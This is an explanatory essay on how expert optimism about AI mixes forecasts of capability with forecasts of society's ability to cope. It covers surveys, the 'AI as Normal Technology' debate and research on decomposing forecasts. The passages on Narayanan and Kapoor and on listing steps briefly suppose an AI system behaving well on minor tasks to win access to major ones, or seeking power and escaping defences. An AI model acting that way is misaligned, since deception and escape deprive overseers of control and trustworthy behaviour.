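# Expert optimism about AI: separating forecasts of capability from forecasts of society's ability to cope

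## What is inside an optimistic AI forecast

Expert optimism about AI is an expert's expectation that the technology's overall effects will be good, or its risks low. In April and May 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public, asked how AI would affect the United States over the next 20 years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5% of experts expected a somewhat or very positive effect, against 42.0% of the public. These answers do not show why the experts were optimistic. An optimistic expert may think AI will advance too slowly to ever become very dangerous, or may expect it to advance quickly but trust governments, companies and the public to deal with the results. Many people presumably believe some of each.

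A precise number is no clearer. Suppose two forecasters, A and B, both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 2%. For simplicity, both consider only two scenarios, fast and slow AI progress, and think slow progress carries no risk.

| Forecaster | Chance of fast progress | Chance of catastrophe if progress is fast | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| B | 80% | 2.5% | 2% |

A thinks fast AI progress would be very dangerous but probably isn't coming. B thinks it probably is coming and that the world will mostly cope. Multiplying the probabilities in each row gives the same overall risk for both.

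Now suppose progress turns out to be fast. A's estimate of the risk rises to 20% and B's to 2.5%, even though neither has learned anything new about how dangerous AI is or how well society copes. Their estimates also diverge well before anyone is certain that progress will be fast. Each increase of ten percentage points in the chance of fast progress adds two points to A's overall risk and a quarter of a point to B's. If strong test results persuade A that the chance of fast progress is 50%, A's estimate rises from 2% to 10%. A government that had accepted 2% as tolerable on A's advice was relying, perhaps unknowingly, on a forecast of how fast the technology would progress.

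Pessimistic figures have the same ambiguity. One person might put the risk of catastrophe at 30% because they are certain of fast progress and think it has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe. Another might reach the same figure because they think fast progress is only 50% likely but would have a 60% chance of ending in catastrophe.

### The terms

A capability forecast predicts what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, leaving aside how widely people use them. It doesn't cover whether the results will be good or bad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes forecasts in which rapid progress raises life expectancy by ten years and leads to over a million fewer deaths from diseases that nobody can currently eradicate. Someone who expects very capable AI soon may be optimistic because they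 expect benefits like these.

Diffusion is the spread of an existing capability into use. It can lag far behind capability and move at very different speeds in different places. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, counted at least 700 million people using leading AI systems every week. In some countries more than half the population used AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10%. The capabilities of the best models do not explain a gap of that size.

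People disagree about how closely diffusion will follow capability, a dispute that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls the "diffusion crux". Some expect regulatory approval, liability concerns, the slow reorganisation of firms and a lack of infrastructure to delay adoption however capable the systems become. Others reply that capable enough systems could overcome those obstacles themselves by learning on the job and adapting to each organisation, which would make the history of earlier technologies a poor guide. It may be impossible to settle the dispute until much stronger systems encounter these barriers.

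Coping capacity is how well institutions and the public can prevent, absorb and repair harm from a given level of AI capability. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more narrowly, for the resources that let a country respond and recover immediately after a shock, such as emergency services and stocks of medicines, and measures long-term adaptation separately. The broader definition here covers both. A coping forecast predicts how strong this capacity will be, either at a given date or at a given level of AI capability.

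The last two terms are unconditional and conditional forecasts. An unconditional forecast is a person's overall probability for an outcome, taking all possible futures into account. A conditional forecast is a person's probability for an outcome assuming some stated condition holds. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) contrasts the ordinary question of whether the Democrats will win the next election with the conditional question of what happens to the chances of a stock market crash if they do. The 2% that A and B share is unconditional, and their 20% and 2.5% are conditional on fast progress.

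A forecast can also be conditional on how society responds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds. They rated the risks both on the assumption that governments and organisations would carry on as they were, with no further measures against AI risks, and on the assumption that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. These assumptions specify how much effort society makes but leave each expert to assume a pace of technological progress, which is the reverse of the "if progress is fast" column in the table.

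### Putting the parts in one formula

Probability theory has a standard rule, the law of total probability, for building an unconditional forecast out of conditional ones. With H for harm, c for a capability scenario (a written description of what AI can do by a set date) and k for a level of coping capacity, it reads:

P(H) = Σc P(c) Σk P(k|c) P(H|c,k)

The sign Σ means "add up over every case", and the vertical bar means "given". For each capability scenario, the formula multiplies the chance of each level of coping capacity in that scenario by the chance of harm if both hold, then adds up the results to get the risk in that scenario. It then multiplies each scenario's risk by the chance that the scenario comes about, and adds these up to get the total. The total will be wrong unless the scenarios don't overlap and together cover every possibility.

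Applying the formula to A and B shows, as the table does not, that their estimates could differ because they disagree about institutions or because they disagree about the technology. Suppose that coping capacity will be either strong or weak, that strong coping removes all the danger, and that fast progress combined with weak coping leads to catastrophe 25% of the time. A's 20% then follows from an 80% chance of weak coping, and B's 2.5% from a 10% chance, so they disagree about institutions. But the same two figures also follow if both put the chance of weak coping at 50%, while A puts the chance of catastrophe in that case at 40% and B puts it at 5%. They would then agree about society and disagree about the technology. B may, for example, think that advanced AI systems are easy to control.

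So a low conditional risk is not by itself evidence that a forecaster has faith in institutions. The term P(H|c,k) covers everything the other two terms leave out, including how hazardous the systems inherently are. It also includes how widely they have spread, unless the forecaster treats spread as a separate step.

The middle term, P(k|c), is the chance of good coping in a particular scenario, which can differ a lot from the chance of good coping in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that optimists and pessimists in LEAP's survey of May and June 2026 agreed that faster progress raises risk by leaving policy and society less time to adapt. But more capable AI can also strengthen defences, for instance against cyberattacks. Fast progress may also be evidence about institutions. If a forecaster believes that competent regulators would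 slow AI down, then weak regulators are more likely in futures where AI advances quickly than in the average future. A forecaster who estimates coping capacity for an average future and applies that figure to a fast one will miss all three effects.

### How institutions enter both forecasts

The line between capability forecasts and coping forecasts doesn't match the line between engineers and governments. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest account of why. It describes harm from AI as the end of a chain of events: someone develops a capability, it spreads to various users, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm occurs, and wider damage follows.

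They call measures that act on development or diffusion "capability-modifying." For example, a company might decline to build a system with a dangerous ability, release it in stages, or cut off customers who break the rules. The term "adaptation" covers measures that act later in the chain, which reduce the expected damage without changing which capabilities exist or how far they have spread.

Bernardi and colleagues use the running example of a criminal who uses AI to write convincing personalised emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access to its systems. The company can make staff contact details harder to find, so that the criminal struggles to send the emails (avoidance). It can train employees to recognise such messages and let very few people open sensitive files (defence). It can also plant false documents among the real ones, so that stolen information is worth less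 (remedy). None of these measures changes the AI model's capabilities. Bernardi and colleagues compare the distinction to the one in climate policy between cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer world.

Institutions can restrict AI systems as well as help society cope with them. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on June 12, 2026, the US government ordered a suspension of foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order restricted the models' diffusion without reducing their capabilities or helping a hospital or bank withstand an attack by someone who still had access. A ban on training certain systems would restrict capability itself. LEAP's median expert gives a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, so forecasters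 do consider this sort of intervention.

Forecaster A's 10% for fast progress could reflect doubt about the technology or confidence that governments will hold development back. In the second case, A is an optimist about institutions after all, and the P(c) term already includes that optimism. Assuming that fast progress has happened means assuming that whatever was supposed to prevent it failed or never existed, so A cannot then count its preventive effect again as a reason for calm. Other measures, such as trained staff and backup systems, still count in full.

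### Economic forecasts that merge the parts

Forecasts of growth and jobs also combine separate questions. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) observe in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that such forecasts are "unavoidably, joint forecasts" of what AI systems will be able to do and how far the technology will spread through the economy. People often mix these forecasts with their views about what governments should do in response.

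In their own survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026, economists gave, on average, a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress in AI capabilities by 2030. Yet the median economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year up to 2030, close to the historical trend. The economists explained their modest growth forecasts by slow adoption, an unfavourable population trend, policy responses and shortages of infrastructure, among other things. A reader who saw only the growth forecasts could mistake them for doubt about AI, when much of the apparent doubt was about these other factors.

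To separate forecasts of AI's capability from forecasts of its economic effects, Karger and colleagues wrote three capability scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days, and in the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Respondents gave each scenario a probability, then forecast the economy both unconditionally and assuming each scenario had come true. The researchers told them that the scenarios described capability, not adoption, and that regulation, social norms or practical difficulties could delay real use. This separates capability from adoption well but not perfectly, because an ability counted as achieved only if AI could exercise it as cheaply and reliably as people do today, and cost partly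 determines how widely AI is adopted.

For the years just before 2050, economists' median growth forecast was 2.5% unconditionally and 3.5% under rapid AI progress. The 3.5% figure is still a joint forecast, because it assumes a given level of AI capability but combines expectations about adoption and policy.

A model can separate AI capability from its economic effects by treating capability as an input. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) assume several paths of AI capability and calculate what each would mean for output, wages and unemployment. On their most modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. Readers who find the result implausible can at least see whether they disagree with the assumed path or with the economics.

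### Who answers the surveys

Much of the evidence on how experts separate these questions comes from LEAP, a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025 and plans to run for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, whom the organisers chose as the kind of people policymakers would be most inclined to consult. By current affiliation, 119 work in AI policy, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry and 68 are economists. About 1,400 members of the American public and 60 superforecasters also answer the survey.

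A superforecaster is a generalist with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Most of the panel's superforecasters earned the label by finishing in the top 2% in a given year of a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The rest did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Their record is on geopolitical questions, and it is uncertain how far that skill carries over to the risk of an AI catastrophe decades from now.

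LEAP has some advantages over a one-off poll. The organisers decide in advance how they will judge each question, tie part of the pay to accuracy and collect written reasons as well as numbers. Those reasons are often the only way to find out whether a forecaster resembles A or B. But experts who agree to fill in long monthly surveys may think differently from those who decline. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the wider group they had set out to sample, and the main findings held. Reweighting can correct only for traits the researchers could observe, such as field or experience, and not for an expert's private hopes for AI.

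## Which forecast an optimistic view rests on

Few optimists publish the separate probabilities that told forecasters A and B apart. A reader can still work out a good deal from what an optimist says by asking five questions:

1. What does the speaker expect AI to be able to do?
2. By when?
3. If AI causes harm, who does the speaker expect to respond?
4. How quickly could they respond, compared with how quickly they would need to?
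5. Would the speaker still be optimistic if progress were twice as fast?

A speaker's capability forecast covers what AI could do and by when, and the coping forecast covers who would respond and how quickly. Asking whether the speaker would still be optimistic if AI progressed twice as fast tests how much the optimism depends on slow progress. An expert who was counting on slow progress would have to answer no, while one who expects society to cope even at that pace would answer yes.

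Someone who would stay optimistic even if AI advanced faster should be asked why. They may trust regulators, think that even very capable systems will be easy to control, or think society will take decades to use new capabilities. Some people would become more optimistic if AI sped up. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports an October 2023 survey in which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked researchers what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. About 39% chose a faster rate, 35% a slower one and 27% the current one. The survey didn't collect their reasons, so those who chose faster progress may trust institutions to keep up or may see little danger in the technology.

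### "AI as Normal Technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society profoundly but over decades, as electricity and the internet did, and that people will stay in control. (Narayanan also co-authored the paper by Murphy and colleagues that introduced LEAP.) They are optimistic about avoiding catastrophe and loss of control, but they warn of inequality, mass surveillance and a declining free press.

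"AI as Normal Technology" accepts that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but doubts that AI will become much more capable than people who have AI to help them. It predicts that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If either prediction fails, that could prove the paper's view wrong.

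Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that people and organisations adopt AI slowly. They examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. When organisations did use complex models, the results could be bad. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had made. Outside such high-stakes work, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor also point to electricity, which barely affected productivity statistics for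 nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings and working practices around it.

Narayanan and Kapoor say this argument holds however much AI research speeds up, because AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. Their optimism therefore depends more on how fast people adopt AI than on how fast research advances. They admit that regulators might struggle to intervene in time if people adopted AI very rapidly, and they call the adoption rate a key metric to track.

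Narayanan and Kapoor also make a separate argument about institutions. They say that companies in mining, meatpacking and aviation once competed by neglecting safety, until regulation forced those companies to bear the costs. They see a similar pattern in self-driving cars, where Cruise lost its licence and fell behind Waymo, a more cautious rival. But they acknowledge that regulators were slow to act on social media, partly because it is hard to trace a social harm to a particular product. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

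These two premises, slow diffusion and institutions that adapt, are linked. Diffusion is slow largely because institutions are slow to change, and that same slowness delays new safety rules. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that regulation is too slow even at the current pace of diffusion. Slow institutional change therefore supports optimism only if institutions adopt AI more slowly than they learn to regulate it.

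The essay's conclusions also depend on the two premises to different degrees:

| Conclusion | Does it need slow diffusion? | Does it need institutions that adapt? |
|---|---|---|
| AI's economic effects will take decades | Yes | No; institutions that resist change make it more likely |
| Regulation can stop companies from competing by neglecting safety | Yes, to give regulators time | Yes |
| Society can limit misuse, such as AI-written phishing emails | No; a criminal can use a new model at once | Yes, because it relies on defences such as email filters and staff training |
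| People will keep control of advanced AI | Partly; AI systems must prove themselves on minor tasks before anyone trusts them with major ones | Yes, because organisations must keep testing and monitoring them |

Slow diffusion could make misuse worse if criminals take up new tools faster than the hospitals and banks they attack. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to favour defenders, who can find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers find them. This is also a forecast about society's ability to cope, because it assumes that someone will fix the flaws.

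Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can keep control of AI also rests on a technical premise. They treat deception by AI systems as an engineering problem that developers can detect and correct. If that is wrong, an AI system could behave well on minor tasks to gain access to major ones. Their opposition to restricting who can obtain powerful AI depends instead on a forecast of capability. They grant that such restrictions might help contain a superintelligence, but they don't expect the kind people usually imagine.

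Much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about coping is advice. They want governments to fund research on AI risks, hire technical experts, build early warning systems and require companies to report failures. A reader who finds the essay reassuring should check whether governments have done these things. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, and they describe only what they consider the median outcome, without giving probabilities.

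### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, published a long response titled *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The response followed several debates. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project debated Kapoor and Narayanan separately, and his colleague Eli Lifland debated Kapoor.

The AI Futures Project's biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is about capability. It expects AI to begin improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, eventually producing systems so capable that arguments about what AI can't do will no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it more likely that AI will gradually take on more of the work of AI research, without a sudden jump. The AI Futures Project doesn't predict a sudden jump either, but argues that smooth growth can still be extremely fast.

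AI researchers don't clearly support either side. Grace and colleagues asked them about the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median researcher gave this argument an even chance of being broadly correct, but gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of reaching human level, and a 60% chance within 30 years.

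The AI Futures Project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor study the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Many people began using these tools without waiting for their employers to buy or approve them.

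Those figures make it hard to argue that caution keeps AI out of important work, but they don't show how much people rely on it. A doctor who asks a chatbot to look for problems in a treatment plan counts as a user and still makes the decision. Hours of use, the measure Narayanan and Kapoor prefer, can understate reliance. The AI Futures Project cites US tariff rates, which some commentators suspected had come from a chatbot, though the government denied it. An official could get a whole tariff policy that way in a single session. Neither measure captures how many important decisions people hand over to AI, which is what matters for risk.

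The two sides also focus on different adopters. The AI Futures Project is most concerned with AI companies, government and the military. AI companies face little regulation and already use their own models in their research. If that use alone can produce runaway progress, the decades hospitals will take to adopt AI won't prevent it. If it can't, Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence about ordinary organisations becomes much more relevant. Their analysis excludes the military, so it doesn't answer the concern about military adoption.

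The same five questions apply to the AI Futures Project's pessimism, except that the last becomes whether the group would still be pessimistic if progress were half as fast. The group is clear about what it expects AI to do and when, but its view of who would respond is harder to identify. In its argument about diffusion, it describes government mainly as an eager user of AI and suggests that companies with superintelligent AI could use it to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. That amounts to a forecast that institutions will fail to restrain the technology, which needs evidence beyond fast progress.

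Slower progress should reduce part of this pessimism. If a self-improvement loop began in ten years instead of two, governments would have eight more years to prepare. But the AI Futures Project also disputes that people can safely control advanced AI without alignment (making its goals match what people intend). If the group is right, extra time helps only if researchers use it to solve alignment. Someone could therefore accept the group's technical argument, reject its timeline and still be quite worried.

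### Optimists who expect fast progress

An optimist who expects fast progress must be relying on institutions to respond quickly or on the technology to be fairly safe. What AI company leaders say about speed doesn't show which they are relying on. The AI Futures Project quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that speeding up AI research is perhaps the most significant use of advanced AI. This is a capability forecast, and it is compatible with any opinion of regulators. To tell whether Altman resembles B, a reader would need to know who he expects to catch a dangerous mistake, and whether they could do so at that pace.

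The technology policy analyst Adam Thierer is more explicit about coping. In *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change*, a summary of a 2026 survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, he predicts that AI will benefit humanity because people have "such remarkable coping capabilities." He expects them to prove it "once again," so the best evidence for or against his prediction is how well societies handled earlier technologies. He names no institution and gives no response time, which makes the prediction hard to test further.

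Surveys of AI industry workers give a rough idea of whom they trust. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,013 American AI experts for the Pew Research Center between August and October 2024. Among those at private companies, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 55% of those at universities. The company employees also trusted companies more, with 39% having little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 60% of the academics. The two groups had similar confidence in government. If trust in institutions explains any of the industry's extra optimism, it is probably trust in companies. However, the survey covered AI workers in general, and their bosses may think differently.

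### What general survey questions leave out

Four surveys often serve as evidence of what experts expect from AI overall, but they asked quite different things.

| Survey | Question | Result | What it captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, April–May 2026 | AI's overall effect on the US over the next 20 years | 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public expected a positive effect | Capability and coping together |
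| Pew, August–October 2024 | AI's effect on the US over the next 20 years | 56% of experts and 17% of the public expected a positive effect | Capability and coping together |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | Long-run effect on humanity, assuming that AI someday outperforms people at every task | 68% of researchers thought good outcomes likelier than bad ones | Coping and the technology's inherent danger, with capability fixed but not its date |
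| Elon University, December 2025–February 2026 | How resilient most people will be in adjusting to AI's role in everyday life | 53% of experts said very or somewhat resilient | Coping by individuals |

In LEAP's spring survey, the more optimistic groups expected faster AI progress, which suggests that their optimism did not come mainly from expecting slow progress. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. Superforecasters, the most optimistic group, gave a median answer of 2028. The median was 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public, the least optimistic group.

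This makes expectations of slow progress an unlikely explanation for the differences between the groups. But it doesn't explain why any individual is optimistic, since the optimistic experts could still be mostly those who expect AI to advance slowly. A forecaster may also expect AI to master programming quickly and everything else slowly.

Pew's question was similar to LEAP's, and experts answered almost the same way in both surveys. The public's answers differed much more, at 17% in Pew's survey and 42.0% in LEAP's. One possible reason is that Pew let people answer "equally positive and negative" or "not sure," and about half the public chose one of these. LEAP's public respondents may also differ from Americans in general.

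Unlike LEAP, Pew also asked about confidence in institutions. In the full results (Pew Research Center, 2025), only 13% of experts had "quite a bit" or "a great deal" of confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. Even if all of them were optimists, at least 43% of all experts, or more than three quarters of the optimists, expected a positive effect without having that much confidence in government. Sixteen percent had the same level of confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Even if the two groups did not overlap and included only optimists, nearly half the optimists would lack that level of confidence in either government or companies.

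Most of the optimistic experts in Pew's survey must therefore have based their optimism on something other than strong confidence in American regulators. They may have had moderate confidence in government, trusted other institutions, expected slow progress or thought AI would do a lot of good without much supervision. The published totals don't show which, and are consistent with anywhere from 9% to 53% of experts being optimistic while having little or no confidence in government. The experts also answered before the 2024 US elections, and the public, at least, has since become more sceptical. The Next Web (2026) reports a later Pew survey in which 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, up from 62% in August 2024.

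In the Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years*, 84% of experts expected AI to be good for medical care and 69% for the economy, but only 18% for the news people get and 11% for elections. Many experts seem to expect large benefits where AI can do useful work, and harm where the result depends on public trust and shared rules. Someone who values cures highly enough could call the overall effect positive while expecting institutions to cope badly with election interference.

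In the AI Impacts survey, by Grace and colleagues, respondents had to assume that machines would at some point do every task better and more cheaply than people, so nobody could give an optimistic answer merely because they doubted this would happen. Under that assumption, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the average probabilities: 23% for an extremely good outcome, 29% for a good one, 21% for a neutral one, 18% for a bad one and 9% for an extremely bad one.

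The question did not specify when such machines would arrive, so a researcher who expected them in 2030 was judging how today's institutions would cope, while one who expected them in 2100 could assume decades of preparation. Expected dates therefore matter when comparing groups. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of forecasters, many of them early in AI careers. Half expected machines this capable by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, about twice the share in the AI Impacts survey. Their shorter timelines may explain some of that difference, since they leave society less time to prepare. The forecasters may also think the technology is more dangerous at any date, and the figures don't separate these two explanations.

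Of the four surveys, only Elon University's included a direct question about coping. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements* reports that 82% of experts expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key systems within ten years, which is mostly a forecast of diffusion. The resilience question covered the period each expert had chosen, so the answers were conditional on a larger role for AI but not on any particular capability. Fifty-three percent expected most people to be very or somewhat resilient, while 45% expected them to be only a little resilient or not at all.

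It is unclear what respondents meant by resilience. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center, many wrote that people would passively accept AI's influence and so feel no need to be resilient. One expert might count such acceptance as successful adjustment and another as failure. The sample is also weak evidence about experts in general. The centre invited more than 4,000 people, who could pass the invitation on, and 386 answered at least one question.

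The wording of the centre's question leaves a larger gap. It asked how well "most people" would adjust, but in their essays the experts called for an "institutions-first" response, including independent safety audits, new liability rules and better-funded enforcement. None of the published multiple-choice questions asked how likely governments or companies were to take any of these steps.

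## Splitting the question and wording its parts

Splitting a forecast into capability and coping shows where an opinion comes from, but it doesn't necessarily make the forecast more accurate. In experiments on simpler quantities, splitting made some kinds of estimate much more accurate and others less accurate.

In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) asked 151 students at the Wharton School to estimate up to five numbers. A random half estimated each number directly, while the other half estimated several parts, from which the researchers calculated the answer. For the number of Americans who dropped out of high school in 1969, for example, the second group estimated the country's population, the percentage of people at school, the percentage of those who were in high school, and the percentage of high school students who dropped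 out.

The researchers measured error by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true number by the smaller, so 1 was a perfect score and 10 meant the estimate was off by a factor of ten in either direction. Splitting did significantly better in nine of 13 comparisons and worse in only one. It helped most with the quantities students knew least about. Students could already estimate the number of American families to within a factor of about 1.3, and splitting barely changed their accuracy. For the number of pounds of tobacco the country produced, 64% of the direct estimates were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the split estimates.

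*Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) tested the limits of this result with 280 people and ten problems. Six problems had answers in the millions or billions. Splitting cut the average error for one of these, the number of car accidents a year, from a factor of 93 to 1.9. Across all six, the median error fell from a factor of about 27 to about 8. The paper describes this gain as roughly 20-fold, but that figure comes from subtracting one error factor from the other. The other four problems had answers of about 4,000 or less, and splitting made the estimates worse for three of them. For the number of Argentines who move to the United States each year, the error grew from a factor of 5 to 47, because people knew no more about the parts than about the total.

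According to MacGregor and Armstrong, splitting works best when the total is hard to estimate, people can estimate the parts more accurately than the total, and errors in the parts don't all go in the same direction. If someone overestimates two parts by 20% each, the product is 44% too high.

The probability of an AI catastrophe meets the first condition. The paper also counts very small probabilities as extreme values, and people have little feel for them. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) cites a 2023 survey about human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, but one in 15 million when they gave odds and saw examples of other unlikely events.

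The other two conditions are more doubtful. The Wharton students could start from the population of the United States, which many of them knew roughly. Nobody knows nearly as much about how institutions would cope with AI that surpasses people at most tasks. The errors may also go in the same direction, since a gloomy forecaster could overestimate both the chance of fast progress and the damage it would do. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that splitting makes AI risk estimates more accurate. The better reason to split is that it distinguishes forecaster A from forecaster B and lets people check the capability forecast against events without waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens.

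### Random error in the parts

People's answers also vary randomly. Someone who estimates the risk of an AI catastrophe on two different days will probably give somewhat different numbers, even if nothing has happened in between. In *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988) derived how this random error carries over from the parts to the total.

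For a simple case, let q be the chance of fast progress, a the risk if progress is fast, and b the risk if it is slow. The total risk is qa + (1 − q)b. If the errors in the three judgments are independent, the variance of the total is approximately

q²σa² + (1 − q)²σb² + (a − b)²σq²

where each σ is the typical size (the standard deviation) of the error in one judgment.

Suppose that every judgment, including a direct judgment of the total, has a typical error of 5 percentage points, and that q is 50%. If a is 40% and b is 20%, the total calculated from the parts has a typical error of 3.7 points, because the errors in a and b partly cancel out. If a is 90% and b is 10%, the typical error is 5.3 points, slightly worse than asking directly, because an error in q then changes the total more. Someone who thinks that fast progress would almost certainly be disastrous and slow progress fairly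 safe should therefore take the most care over the capability forecast.

The gain in the first case disappears if the errors in a and b are always in the same direction. Splitting also doesn't remove a steady bias, such as a tendency to expect the worst.

### Lists raise estimates and chains lower them

How a forecaster splits a question can raise or lower the answer. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained one such effect in 1994 with support theory. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description has a "support", roughly the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of A, as opposed to B, is the support for A divided by the total support for A and B. Naming specific ways A could happen brings more evidence to mind, so A seems more likely even though it is the same event.

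In one of their experiments, students put the chance that a randomly chosen American death had a natural cause at 58% on average. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average estimates added up to 73%. Listing unnatural causes separately raised the total for those from 32% to 53%. More than 90% of American deaths are natural, so the separate listing made the estimate for natural causes more accurate and the estimate for unnatural causes less accurate. Listing possibilities separately raises an estimate even when it is already too high.

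A long chain of required steps usually does the opposite. In August 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver got this figure by naming six stages that Trump had to survive and giving each a 50% chance. Trump won. One surprise can't prove that 2% was wrong, but multiplying in this way has known weaknesses:

- Surviving one stage is evidence about the next. If two steps each look 50% likely in advance, but the second is 90% likely once the first has happened, the chance of both is 45%. Multiplying the two original figures gives 25%.
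- People hesitate to give probabilities near 100%. Five steps that are each 95% likely have a 77% chance of all happening, if each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened. A cautious forecaster who rates each step at 80% gets 33%.
- The event may not need every step. Someone who multiplies the steps of one route to a catastrophe has estimated the risk of that route alone.

In AI forecasts, both effects can work in favour of either optimists or pessimists.

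| | Listing ways it could happen | Listing steps it requires |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | Naming engineered viruses, attacks on power grids and loss of control raises the estimated risk | Requiring a system to want power, escape and defeat every defence lowers the estimated risk |
| Society copes | Naming regulators, courts, insurers and security companies raises confidence | Requiring officials to notice a problem, agree on its cause, pass a law and enforce it lowers confidence |

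An optimist who multiplies the probabilities of ten steps to catastrophe, and also lists ten institutions that might prevent it, therefore lowers the estimated risk in two ways, and a pessimist can raise it by doing the reverse. A fair comparison describes failure and success in equal detail and includes an "anything else" category in each list. A chain should have few steps, and the forecaster should judge each one assuming the earlier ones have happened.

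### Wording the capability question

Splitting a question helps only if everyone understands the parts in the same way. The slow, moderate and rapid scenarios of Karger and colleagues are a good model. They describe AI's abilities at the end of 2030 in five areas: research, problem-solving, creativity, agency (acting independently over several steps) and robotics. For each scenario, respondents gave the probability that it would be the most common choice if a panel of experts looked back from that date and picked the best match for reality.

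The instruction to judge capability and ignore adoption matters because questions that include adoption get very different answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* compares two results from the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues. The median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines.

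The computing also had to cost no more than a suitable professional's 2025 salary for the same amount of time, and the AI generally had to be at least as reliable as people who do the task for a living. Without these requirements, one respondent might count an expensive demonstration that works one time in ten, while another might count only a product that a small business could use.

Anyone writing a capability question can follow the same procedure:

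1. Choose one date, and use it for every scenario.
2. Describe abilities through tasks that an outsider could check, such as repairing a leaking pipe in an unfamiliar house.
3. State how cheap and how reliable the AI must be.
4. Tell respondents to leave out adoption, new laws and good or bad consequences.
5. Make the scenarios cover every possible future, if necessary by asking which one is the closest match.
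6. Say who will decide which scenario came true.
7. Ask for probabilities that add up to 100%.

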